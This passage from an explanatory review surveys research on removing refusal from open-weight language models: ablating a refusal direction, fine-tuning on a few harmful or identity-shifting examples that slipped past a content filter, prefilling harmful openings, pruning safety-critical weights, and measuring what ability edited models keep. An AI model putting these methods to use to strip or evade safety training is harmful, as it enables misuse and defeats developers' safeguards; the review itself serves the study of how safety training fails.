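| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

No MMLU or GSM8K score changed by more than 1.5 points, and the mathematics scores rose about as often as they fell. Removing refusal this way therefore preserves nearly all of the knowledge and reasoning that these tests measure.

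Every model scored lower on TruthfulQA, however, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. The team suggests that this test is closely related to refusal, since its questions include conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation. A model that is less likely to refuse a request may also be less likely to reject a false premise. The result was an early sign that the edit affects more than refusal, and Fafuła (2026) has since reported in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* that it measurably changes how a model makes decisions.

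### What fine-tuning and ablation each require

The two methods differ more in what a person needs to have and do than in cost. By mid-2024, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model to stop refusing also cost only a few dollars.

Fine-tuning needs either harmful answers for the model to imitate or a judge model to score the model's own answers. Training also takes more memory than running the model, even with LoRA.

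Ablation needs two lists of requests but no answers to them. The model only has to read the requests, as it does in ordinary use, and the remaining steps are averaging and subtraction. Young (2026) reports in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the method requires a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single GPU. These prompts are a kind of data, so a July article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, is slightly wrong that editing the weights needs no training data. But the prompts contain no harmful information, and many are available in public test sets.

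In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers changed the weights and then observed how the model behaved. Ablation starts from a specific claim about how the network represents refusal, and the model stops refusing only if that claim is at least roughly right. The paper therefore interested researchers who study how networks work internally, as well as people who wanted unrestricted models.

In a later comment on the preview post, Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, reconsidered the decision to publish it. The team had reasoned that publication added no new risk, because fine-tuning was already cheap and the base versions of all the models were public. Nanda had also thought that anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one. He now considers this a mistake, writing that "there was real demand". He thinks the method spread because it was easier and cheaper than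 fine-tuning and because other people wrote libraries and tutorials for it. He still believes that open models without refusals would have been available even if the team had not published.

### Limits of the finding

Arditi and colleagues, who presented the work at NeurIPS in 2024, describe it as an existence proof. It shows that a direction with these effects exists in each model, but not that their method is the best way to find it. They chose the name "refusal direction" for convenience. The direction might represent harm or danger, which then leads to refusal, or it might not correspond to any concept that people have a word for. The experiment also does not explain how the network computes the feature from a request, or how the feature leads to a refusal.

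They also found that the direction taken from a chat model already separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the corresponding base model. Safety training may therefore use a distinction learned in pretraining instead of creating one. Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction differed before and after post-training. The two findings could both be right, because a base model can represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests without using it to decide how to reply.

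Researchers also dispute whether a single direction accounts for all refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them has much the same effect.

### Larger and newer models

The largest model in the 2024 experiments had 72 billion parameters, and the researchers warned that their finding might not hold for larger models or for models with different training. Shi and colleagues later applied a one-direction edit to GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters and a substantially different internal design. Refusals fell by between 41 and 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests, and they detected no change in capability. Some refusals, mainly those concerning violence, sexual content and hate, survived every edit they tried.

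*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) applied the same standard procedure to 24 open-weight models ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. Some lost refusals in every subject, while others, including Mistral Large and GLM 4.7, barely changed. The type of safety training and the model's architecture helped predict the outcome, but size did not. No model's MMLU score fell by more than 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

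The procedure used a direction drawn from cybersecurity requests and edited only some of each model's layers, so a model that resisted it might not resist a version tailored to that model. The team counted refusals by matching phrases, and the results also depended heavily on the test requests. In Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model, refusal of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on the team's own set but only from 88% to 51% on requests from public benchmarks.

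The method has been public since 2024, so developers might have made newer models harder to edit. Young tested this with five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Young applied several direction-based edits to each model, with the same search effort and the same limit on how much an edit could change the model's replies to harmless requests. A judge model then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. After editing, the newer model's refusal rate was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than the older model's, depending on the pair and the method.

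Only the increase in the OLMo pair clearly exceeded the variation Young would expect between repeated runs. In the Gemma pair, the increase came from a set of requests for malicious code, and on the public test sets the newer model kept less refusal than its predecessor. Young also tried an edit that does not look for a direction, after which the newer models kept anywhere from 26 points less refusal to 34 points more than their predecessors. Someone who had tested a single pair, with one method and one set of requests, could have concluded either that refusal is harder to remove from newer models or that it is easier.

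## Why so small a change is enough

Training on ten examples or removing one direction can undo much of a model's safety training. Researchers have looked for the reason in the model's activations, in the first words of its replies and in its weights. They have found part of an explanation in each, but later experiments have revised most of the early conclusions.

### One direction or many

The simplest explanation is that refusal depends on a single direction, so erasing it removes refusal. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in every model they tried. But they found it by averaging activations, which yields only one direction for each layer and token position, so they could not tell whether there were others.

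In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found refusal directions by training instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it barely changed the replies to harmless requests. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, the trained directions removed refusal about as well as averaged ones, and the loss on TruthfulQA, the test on which ablated models usually do worse, was 40% smaller on average. Some of the loss with averaged directions therefore seems to come from an imprecise direction rather than from the absence of refusal.

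The team then looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. Starting from perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N, they considered every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

Such a region is called a cone. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because a negative weight would push against refusal. The team drew 256 directions from each cone and tested the effect of removing each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their activation vectors are longer.

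These directions might still all reflect one mechanism. Later layers can mix perpendicular directions, and the team found that removing one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore trained new directions with the stricter requirement that removing one must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several directions met this requirement, and removing any one of them reduced refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose steadily as the team removed more of them together, and with four removed it was higher than when they removed the averaged direction. Removing several averaged directions from different layers produced no such gain. This is good evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal, though the team trained every direction on the same target replies and may have missed mechanisms that differ more.

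Removing one direction can be enough even when a model represents refusal in several dimensions, as Young notes in a review of this literature. Most directions in a cone suppress refusal when removed alone, so a cone gives an editor more ways to succeed.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concern hate speech or crime, and others concern questions that are incomplete or assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, at similar rates. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral judgment, a legal warning or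 a short expression of confusion.

To explain this, the team used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break an activation down into a few recognisable features. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while many others were active in only one or a few. Each refusal direction is therefore a different mixture of shared and specific features.

A simplified calculation shows how the directions can differ so much and behave so similarly. Suppose every kind of refusal combines a shared core, *c*, with its own style, *s*, in equal parts, and that all of these are perpendicular and of length 1:

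d₁ = (c + s₁)/√2 and d₂ = (c + s₂)/√2

The cosine similarity of d₁ and d₂ is 0.5, in the middle of the measured range. But adding either one pushes the activation equally far along *c*, so either can trigger refusal.

Removal depends more on which direction is used. Removing d₁ from an activation that consists only of *c* leaves half of the core in place. Averaging 11 such directions cancels most of the styles, and removing the average leaves only a twelfth of the core. The ablation results roughly follow this pattern. In Gemma, no single-category direction stopped more than 14% of the refusals in a mixed test, whereas a direction from all 11 categories stopped 81%. In Llama 3 the figures were 39% and 70%. Qwen 7B fits less well, because its best single-category direction stopped 74% and the mixed one 87%. The directions used for abliteration usually come from varied harmful requests, which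 may be one reason they work so broadly.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A direction that controls refusal could represent either the harmfulness of a request or the decision to decline it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the two in different places. Chat software adds a few tokens after each request to mark the end of the user's turn. When the team left these tokens out, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal often forms at these tokens. The team therefore compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

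Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal are hard to separate except when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the last token of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for other requests that it answered. Activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused changed in the opposite direction, from resembling those for other harmless requests to resembling those for other refused requests. The activations reflected harmfulness first and the coming decision a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

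Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the team designed a test to tell the two apart. They gave a model a harmless request and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. The team concluded that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm.

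A commenter on the team's post pointed out a weakness in this test, which counts "No" as a refusal. If the refusal direction just makes such words more likely, it will produce "No" whatever the model's judgment is. This happened with a harmful request, where adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The test therefore shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that the judgment of harm stays the same. The team agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words directly.

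Altered models provide stronger evidence. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left its internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Gemma 3 12B gave lower harm ratings after training on a single prompt, but this need not conflict with that result, because the ratings were part of the model's written output and did not measure its internal signal.

Even with its weights unchanged, a model can recognize a translated request as harmful and still comply. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models on harmful requests in 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of requests in the languages with the most training data and over 70% in those with much less. In many of the languages where the models often complied, a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests by the models' activations. This signal broke down only in the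 languages with the least data. The classifier's success shows that the activations contain this information, but doesn't prove that the model uses it. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal.

The separation between harmfulness and refusal may explain why fine-tuning on a few examples about one subject can weaken refusal on all subjects. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies across risk categories, while the refusal direction is more uniform. They suggest that fine-tuning often changes the shared refusal signal, which affects every category at once.

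Further evidence suggests that models start to distinguish harmful from harmless requests before safety training. The exploratory post *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* describes taking harmfulness directions from different stages of a model's training and using them to steer the finished model. Directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect in the expected way, and those from any stage of post-training had a much larger one. Post-training apparently strengthens the distinction or connects it more firmly to the model's behaviour.

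### The first few words of a reply

In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid safety training with ten examples and inferred that such training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) made that idea precise by arguing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

They compared safety-trained models with their base versions on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At every position in the answer, they gave both models the request and the answer so far, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

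D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where *p(v)* and *q(v)* are the probabilities that the safety-trained and base models give to token *v*, and the sum covers every possible token. If the two models agree completely, D is zero. Suppose only two tokens were possible. If the trained model gave them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model 0.2 and 0.8, D would be about 1.5. With 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.45 and 0.55, it would be about 0.005.

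In Llama 2 and Gemma, the safety-trained model diverged strongly from the base model for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would. Supplying the opening tokens of a harmful answer raised the share of requests that the safety-trained models answered harmfully, from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

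The opposite experiment tested base models, which have no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the figure fell to 2.1% when the team made its replies begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model's training data contains enough refusals for it to continue one that has been started, so safety training can achieve most of its effect just by making the opening more likely.

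The team also explained why training would have this result. People who write example replies do not start to give harmful instructions and then break off to refuse, so the examples never show the model how to recover from a harmful start. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model writes itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever starts a harmful answer, so training has little opportunity to correct what would come next.

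Fine-tuning reverses this change in the first few tokens, where it is concentrated. When the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the error and the resulting adjustments were largest for those tokens. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The team also found that safety training lasted longer when they limited how far fine-tuning could change the opening tokens, which suggests that these tokens are the weak point.

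Safety training is often shallow, but later work shows that its depth depends on how developers do it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar token-by-token measurement for three models trained on safety data in a different order. Between token positions 20 and 100, the new order suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. The models were also less likely to continue unsafely when a reply had already begun that way.

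Second, a model can continue a harmful answer even while its activations indicate that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, inserted them partway through replies and examined the activations there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart at these markers as the replies went on, but the signal was much weaker at the ordinary words around them. This fits the finding that refusal forms at the markers after a request. Models seem to use this signal mainly just before a reply starts.

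### A small share of the weights

If safety depended on relatively few weights, that might also explain why it is easy to remove. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for those weights in two Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much each weight, W, matters to a given set of replies with the score

I = |W × ∂L/∂W|

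L is the model's loss on those replies, the same quantity that fine-tuning reduces, and ∂L/∂W is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. The score approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The team calculated the score for both refusals and ordinary helpful replies, then selected weights that scored high for refusals but not for helpful replies.

Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. When the team removed the weights that mattered most to refusals without sparing those needed for other tasks, average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Sparing those weights kept accuracy above 0.50, though some ability was still lost. The change is sparse only relative to the model's size, since 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights.

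Wei and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning removes refusal by damaging these weights. If it does, freezing them so that training cannot change them should preserve refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary harmless examples while freezing different shares of the weights, starting with those most important for safety.

| Attack success rate after training (%) | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
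|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% of weights frozen | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% of weights frozen | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% of weights frozen | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing weights helped against fine-tuning on ten examples, but against 50 or more it made almost no difference until two-thirds of the weights were frozen, and little even then. Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so the rates are probably too high, but the comparison between rows should still hold. Fine-tuning can evidently remove refusal without altering the weights that produce it. They suggest that it creates new pathways that bypass those weights.

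Two years later, a team that included two of the same researchers searched for a different set of weights, the ones a model uses to write harmful answers once refusal is out of the way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, setting between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights to zero greatly reduced harmful answers. In the smallest model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The effect persisted when the team also disabled refusal. The model then often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, but it did nearly as well as before on most standard tests. Weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for unrelated kinds, such as hate speech.

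The ability to write harmful answers was much easier to isolate in safety-trained models than in base models. In the OLMo 3 7B series, which has public checkpoints from every stage of training, the separation beyond refusal itself appeared once the developer began training the model to prefer acceptable replies over unacceptable ones. Safety training therefore changes which weights the model uses to produce harmful text, in addition to adding refusal phrases.

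That reorganisation does not erase what the model knows. Models that had lost the weights for harmful answers could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the answers, though some had the right form but little usable content. The evidence for distinct regions of weights is also mixed. Orgad and colleagues cite another 2026 study that looked for a cleanly separable safety subspace in the weights and did not find one.

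### Abilities that safety training leaves in place

All of these accounts describe safety training as a gate that influences whether a model uses an ability in reply to a request, but leaves most of the ability intact. The model may detect that a request is harmful, contain the knowledge needed to answer it and be able to write the answer, yet still refuse because of a signal that forms just before the reply.

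Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested this for hazardous knowledge in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. They also rewrote the questions without the answer options and put each open question to Llama 3.1 8B ten times and to Qwen3 8B eight times. The models refused a substantial share of the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. They were also right about as often on the questions they tended to refuse as on those they never refused.

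In Llama, the refusal signal was much weaker for the multiple-choice version. For questions the model usually refused, the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in the open form. In the multiple-choice form, the similarity was under 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. When the team disabled the components that select an answer letter, the probability of the usual first token of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. The increase was small, but disabling the same number of random components had almost no effect. The evidence for Qwen was weaker.

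These results show that a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge. The models may still be unable to give competent help with a weapon, because explaining a procedure is harder than picking the right option out of four.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations overlap because they describe the same process at different points. The weights produce the activations at the end of the prompt, and those activations determine the first token of the reply. But the explanations lead to different predictions about what fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning might weaken the refusal signal, in which case a fine-tuned model should show less of it on harmful requests, and adding the direction back should restore refusal. Or it might leave the signal in place and teach the model to answer anyway.

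The freezing experiment favours the second possibility. Zhao and colleagues' work does too, since according to its summary, fine-tuning had minimal impact on the internal signs of both harmfulness and refusal. The large changes that Qi, Panda and colleagues measured in the first tokens fit either possibility. A more direct test would be to copy activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, layer by layer, to find where refusal returns.

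Another useful experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one to suppress harmful text only at the start of a reply and the other to suppress it throughout, and then erase the refusal direction from both. The second copy should still suppress harmful text if the main weakness is that safety training is shallow, but both copies should produce it if suppression relies on the same direction throughout the reply. Testing whether a model can recover from a harmful opening does not settle this, because that test does not edit the weights or activations.

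The explanation may also depend on model size. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 35 billion parameters. As models got larger, Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with more dimensions, and Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for harmful answers became easier to separate. An explanation that fits an 8-billion-parameter model may be incomplete for an open model a hundred times larger.

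## What the altered model keeps, what it loses and whether its character changes

Safety training leaves most of a model's abilities in place, so removing refusal should make those abilities available again. Tests largely confirm this. But every removal method changes weights or activations that the model also uses for other work, and some do serious damage. A model that no longer refuses can still give wrong or useless answers, and its judgement can shift even on questions it would never have refused.

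### General ability

When Arditi and colleagues erased one direction, knowledge and mathematics scores changed by at most 1.5 points in the largest model of each family. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) found that the loss can be much larger. Young applied published versions of abliteration to 16 chat models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, but had scores from before and after the edit for only three, each edited with three versions of abliteration. The table gives each model's original score, then the range of its scores after editing.

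| Score (%) | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.4 → 49.0–49.4 | 44.6 → 40.1–44.4 | 77.8 → 77.6–78.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 → 59.0–59.5 | 48.5 → 47.6–48.4 | 83.3 → 83.1–83.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 68.0 → 66.5–68.0 | 70.9 → 52.1–72.4 | 78.6 → 77.1–78.5 |

Scores for knowledge and everyday reasoning never fell by more than 1.6 points. Changes in mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8 for Yi. Each mathematics score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the small changes may be noise, but Yi's loss is far too large to be noise.

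Young suggests that the parts of a network that do mathematics may overlap with those that represent refusal. However, two of the three edits left Yi's mathematical ability intact, so removing refusal does not seem to require this loss. Young measured remaining refusals only in the version with the large loss, though, so the other two edits may have preserved mathematics partly by removing less refusal.

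Mathematics may also be more sensitive because a solution has many steps and one mistake can spoil the answer, whereas a multiple-choice question about a fact has no such chain of steps. A model that gets each step right 95.8% of the time solves about 71% of eight-step problems (0.958⁸). If the edit lowers the accuracy of each step to 92.2%, the model solves only 52%. A drop of less than four points per step would be enough to produce Yi's loss.

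People who edit models often check for damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions for the first token of its replies to harmless requests. This divergence is a poor guide to lost ability. Under the same version of the edit, it was 0.32 for Mistral and 0.25 for Yi, yet Mistral's mathematics score fell by 0.2 points and Yi's by 18.8. In the later comparison of older and newer releases, Young again found that capping the divergence did not limit the loss of ability.

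Among eight models that Young edited in the same way, those with the largest divergence, meaning the largest change in their replies to harmless requests, also tended to keep the most refusal. DeepSeek 7B had a divergence of 0.04 and refused 16 of 100 harmful requests after the edit, while Qwen 2.5 7B had a divergence of 1.65 and refused 42. Some models are evidently harder to edit without side effects than others, and these effects can occur even when the edit leaves much of the refusal in place.

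### Answering and getting it right

Some altered models answer harmful requests but keep the warnings. When Young searched 900 replies for stock phrases, 72.2% appeared to comply, whereas a trained classifier counted 95.7% as complying. Most of the difference came from replies that gave a disclaimer and then answered. Keyword matching understated the attack's success here, although it usually overstates it.

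Other models refuse openly less often and become more evasive. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes removing parts of the refusal direction from Gemma 2 9B. For one group of requests, open refusals fell from 65% of replies to 40%, while deflections, in which the model changes the subject or reframes the request without declining it, rose from 35% to 50%. The remaining 10% of replies were neither. Because the edit was partial, this result doesn't show how a fully abliterated model behaves, but it does show that a model can still avoid many requests after its refusal rate falls.

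A model that tries to help is still limited by what it knows and can do. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) tested whether removing refusal makes models better at legitimate security work, such as classifying vulnerabilities and repairing code. They gave each of three small Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) 30 security tasks and 10 requests for help with misuse, with and without the model's refusal direction.

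The average security score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46 to 0.50. The rate of unsafe compliance with the misuse requests rose from 10% (3 of 30 replies) to 47% (14 of 30). In this test, removing refusal made the models much more willing to assist with misuse but only slightly more useful for the permitted work.

Removing refusal could raise the security score only a little, because the original models declined just 17% of the security tasks. They scored 0.46 overall, so if a refusal scores zero, they averaged 0.46 / 0.83, or about 0.55, on the tasks they attempted. A model that attempted every task and did equally well would also score about 0.55. The drop in refusals may explain little of even the actual rise to 0.50, because erasing a random direction reduced refusals just as much, to 11%, but gave a score of only 0.47.

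LoRA training on 240 security examples helped far more, raising the average score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. Some of this gain may come from the models learning to answer in the form that scores well. On four repair tasks that Isaac and Gervais checked by running the code, the original model and the one without its refusal direction each passed one, and the trained model passed two.

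These measurements are rough. In a pilot with fewer prompts, erasing the refusal direction lowered the security score in three of four models. Erasing four directions together raised the score to 0.51 without increasing unsafe compliance, which is hard to reconcile with the result for one direction. Isaac and Gervais also erased directions only while the models were running, so they did not test the permanent version of the edit.

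In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) separated willingness from skill more cleanly. They asked three sizes of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder, each before and after abliteration, to add a specified, well-known security flaw to safe programs. Such flawed programs are useful for training software that detects flaws, but models often refuse to write them.

| Model size (parameters) | Refusals before the edit | Success after the edit |
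|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5% or 73%, depending on the source of the programs | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

After the edit, all three models refused few or none of the requests, and more than 93% of their code was syntactically valid. Before the edit, the largest model already had the skill but refused every request. The smallest had hardly refused at all, so its failures came from a lack of skill, which removing refusal could not fix. The two larger models succeeded about equally often, probably because the task was easy for both, and a harder task might well show a difference between them.

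The success rates are probably somewhat too low. Carleo and colleagues counted a success only if at least one of three automatic checkers flagged the code and two people then agreed that it contained the flaw, so flawed code that all three checkers missed counted as a failure. But they kept an edited model only if it still wrote fluent text and plausible code, so their results describe edits that went well. They also tested only one kind of flaw in one programming language.

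The harm from removing refusal from an open-weight model depends on how capable the model is. The same edit can make a strong model much more useful for harmful tasks while barely changing a weak one, even if both end up with the same refusal rate.

### Losses under jailbreaks

A much larger loss of ability, of up to 92%, appears in discussions of altered models. It comes from Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, who studied jailbreaks. It is hard to measure how good a harmful answer is, so they made models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to decline school mathematics or multiple-choice questions about biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers. For each jailbreak, they calculated

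loss = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The second accuracy counts only the questions the model answered. If a model originally got 90% right and gets 45% of its jailbroken answers right, the loss is 50%.

The largest drop in accuracy came from a jailbreak in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. Under this jailbreak it lost up to 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% of its answers correct. Some other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and how often a jailbreak worked had no clear relation to how much accuracy the model lost.

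The team also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training by rewording mathematics problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, which made the model refuse most of them. The largest loss in this test was 26%.

Young cites the 92% figure alongside studies of abliteration, but it measures the effect of disguising or complicating the prompt, which is unnecessary when a model's weights have been altered. In the same experiments, fine-tuning the models to answer again largely preserved their accuracy. That fine-tuning used correct answers on the forbidden subject, which may have helped, but the result is consistent with the small losses that most edited models show on standard tests.

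Even with jailbreak prompts, more capable models lose less of their performance. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum effort setting.

### Trait or reflex

Tests of ability don't show whether removing refusal changes the model's character. In Marks and colleagues' persona account, refusal is one of the assistant character's traits. Alternatively, refusal may be more like a reflex, a separate mechanism that responds to harmful requests and can be removed without changing the assistant's character.

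Changing a model's character might switch off refusal even if removing refusal doesn't change its character. Evidence for one of these claims therefore need not count against the other, and researchers have to test them separately.

### Changing the character first

The researchers who removed refusal with ten harmful examples in 2023 also tried ten examples that contained nothing harmful. These gave the model a new identity as an assistant devoted to obedience and showed it carrying out ordinary requests in that role. Neither OpenAI's content filter nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The researchers then addressed both models by the new identity and gave them harmful requests.

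| Harmfulness rate (%) | Before | 3 passes through the examples | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0 | 54.2 | 72.1 | 68.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 7.3 | 49.1 | 87.3 |

The original models received the same description of the new identity in a prompt, yet gave none of the most harmful answers (the zeros in the first column). They gave such answers only after training to play the character. The training examples contained no harmful answers, so the models cannot have learned to comply by copying harmful text.

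This supports the persona view, but it has another possible explanation. The ten examples also taught the models to open every reply with a fixed statement of agreement. Safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, so this opening alone could have prevented refusals, whatever the model's persona. The test also invoked the new identity in every request, so it doesn't show how often the models would have refused requests that didn't invoke it. Training some models on the identity without the opening, and others on the opening without the identity, would separate the two explanations.

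More recent work changes a model's character by altering its activations. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in activation space for character traits such as malice or a tendency to flatter. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), Zhong and Li found such a direction for compliance. They compared average activations, as in the search for the refusal direction, but used prompts that told the model to be compliant or the opposite. They then added this direction to the activations while the model processed 313 harmful requests.

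In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. But 56% of the altered model's replies were incoherent or otherwise broken, and only 42% were readable and did not refuse. Part of the fall therefore reflects damage to the model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, refusals fell from 69% to 32%. The Qwen figures are less reliable, because the same scoring labelled 26% of the unaltered model's replies as broken.

The compliance direction and the refusal direction are only weakly opposed. Their cosine similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, whereas exact opposites would score −1. Adding ten units of the compliance direction in Llama therefore subtracts only about 1.8 units along the refusal direction, so most of the effect must arise in some other way. If the compliance direction were just the refusal direction reversed, the experiment would show nothing about character.

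Zhong and Li looked for that effect by adding the compliance direction at layer 20 and strengthening the refusal direction at an earlier or later layer. Strengthening it at layer 14 did not bring refusals back, but strengthening it at layer 22 raised the refusal rate to 43%. They conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal, but the compliant persona stops it from affecting the reply.

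One of their main results is weaker than it looks. Removing the compliance direction restored refusals to 96.8%, but they removed it at the same layer where they had just added it, which largely undoes the addition. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and that restored refusals to 85.9%, whereas removing a random direction there had no effect. The automatic judges also disagreed sharply about some replies. When the team added the refusal direction early, one judge rated 98% of Llama's replies unsafe and another found almost nothing harmful in them.

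Compliance may also not be a character trait in the way that malice or patience is. The questions used to find the compliance direction included requests for information without warnings, which is close to asking the model not to refuse. The experiment is good evidence that something other than the refusal direction can control refusal, but it is less clear that this is a persona.

### What happens to the assistant when refusal goes

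In preliminary tests, Arditi and colleagues saw no change after ablation in the models' chat personality or in their behaviour outside refusal. They therefore thought that ablation works differently from jailbreaks that prompt a model to play another role.

Measurements of the assistant axis, Lu and colleagues' line between the default assistant and other characters, support the same conclusion. Zhong and Li found that the refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to this axis, with a cosine similarity of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. This suggests that refusal and the assistant character are distinct, even though staying near the assistant end of the axis helps a model keep refusing under role-play.

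A short calculation shows what this means for ablation. Let r̂ be the refusal direction, â the assistant axis (both of length 1), x an activation and x′ the same activation after ablation. The position along the assistant axis changes by

âᵀx′ − âᵀx = −(r̂ᵀx)(âᵀr̂)

If an activation extends ten units along the refusal direction, erasing that direction in Llama moves the activation by −10 × (−0.12) = 1.2 units along the assistant axis, a small shift towards the default assistant. This gives no reason to expect that an abliterated model will stop acting as the assistant, though the calculation covers only one layer, and later layers can mix directions that start out perpendicular.

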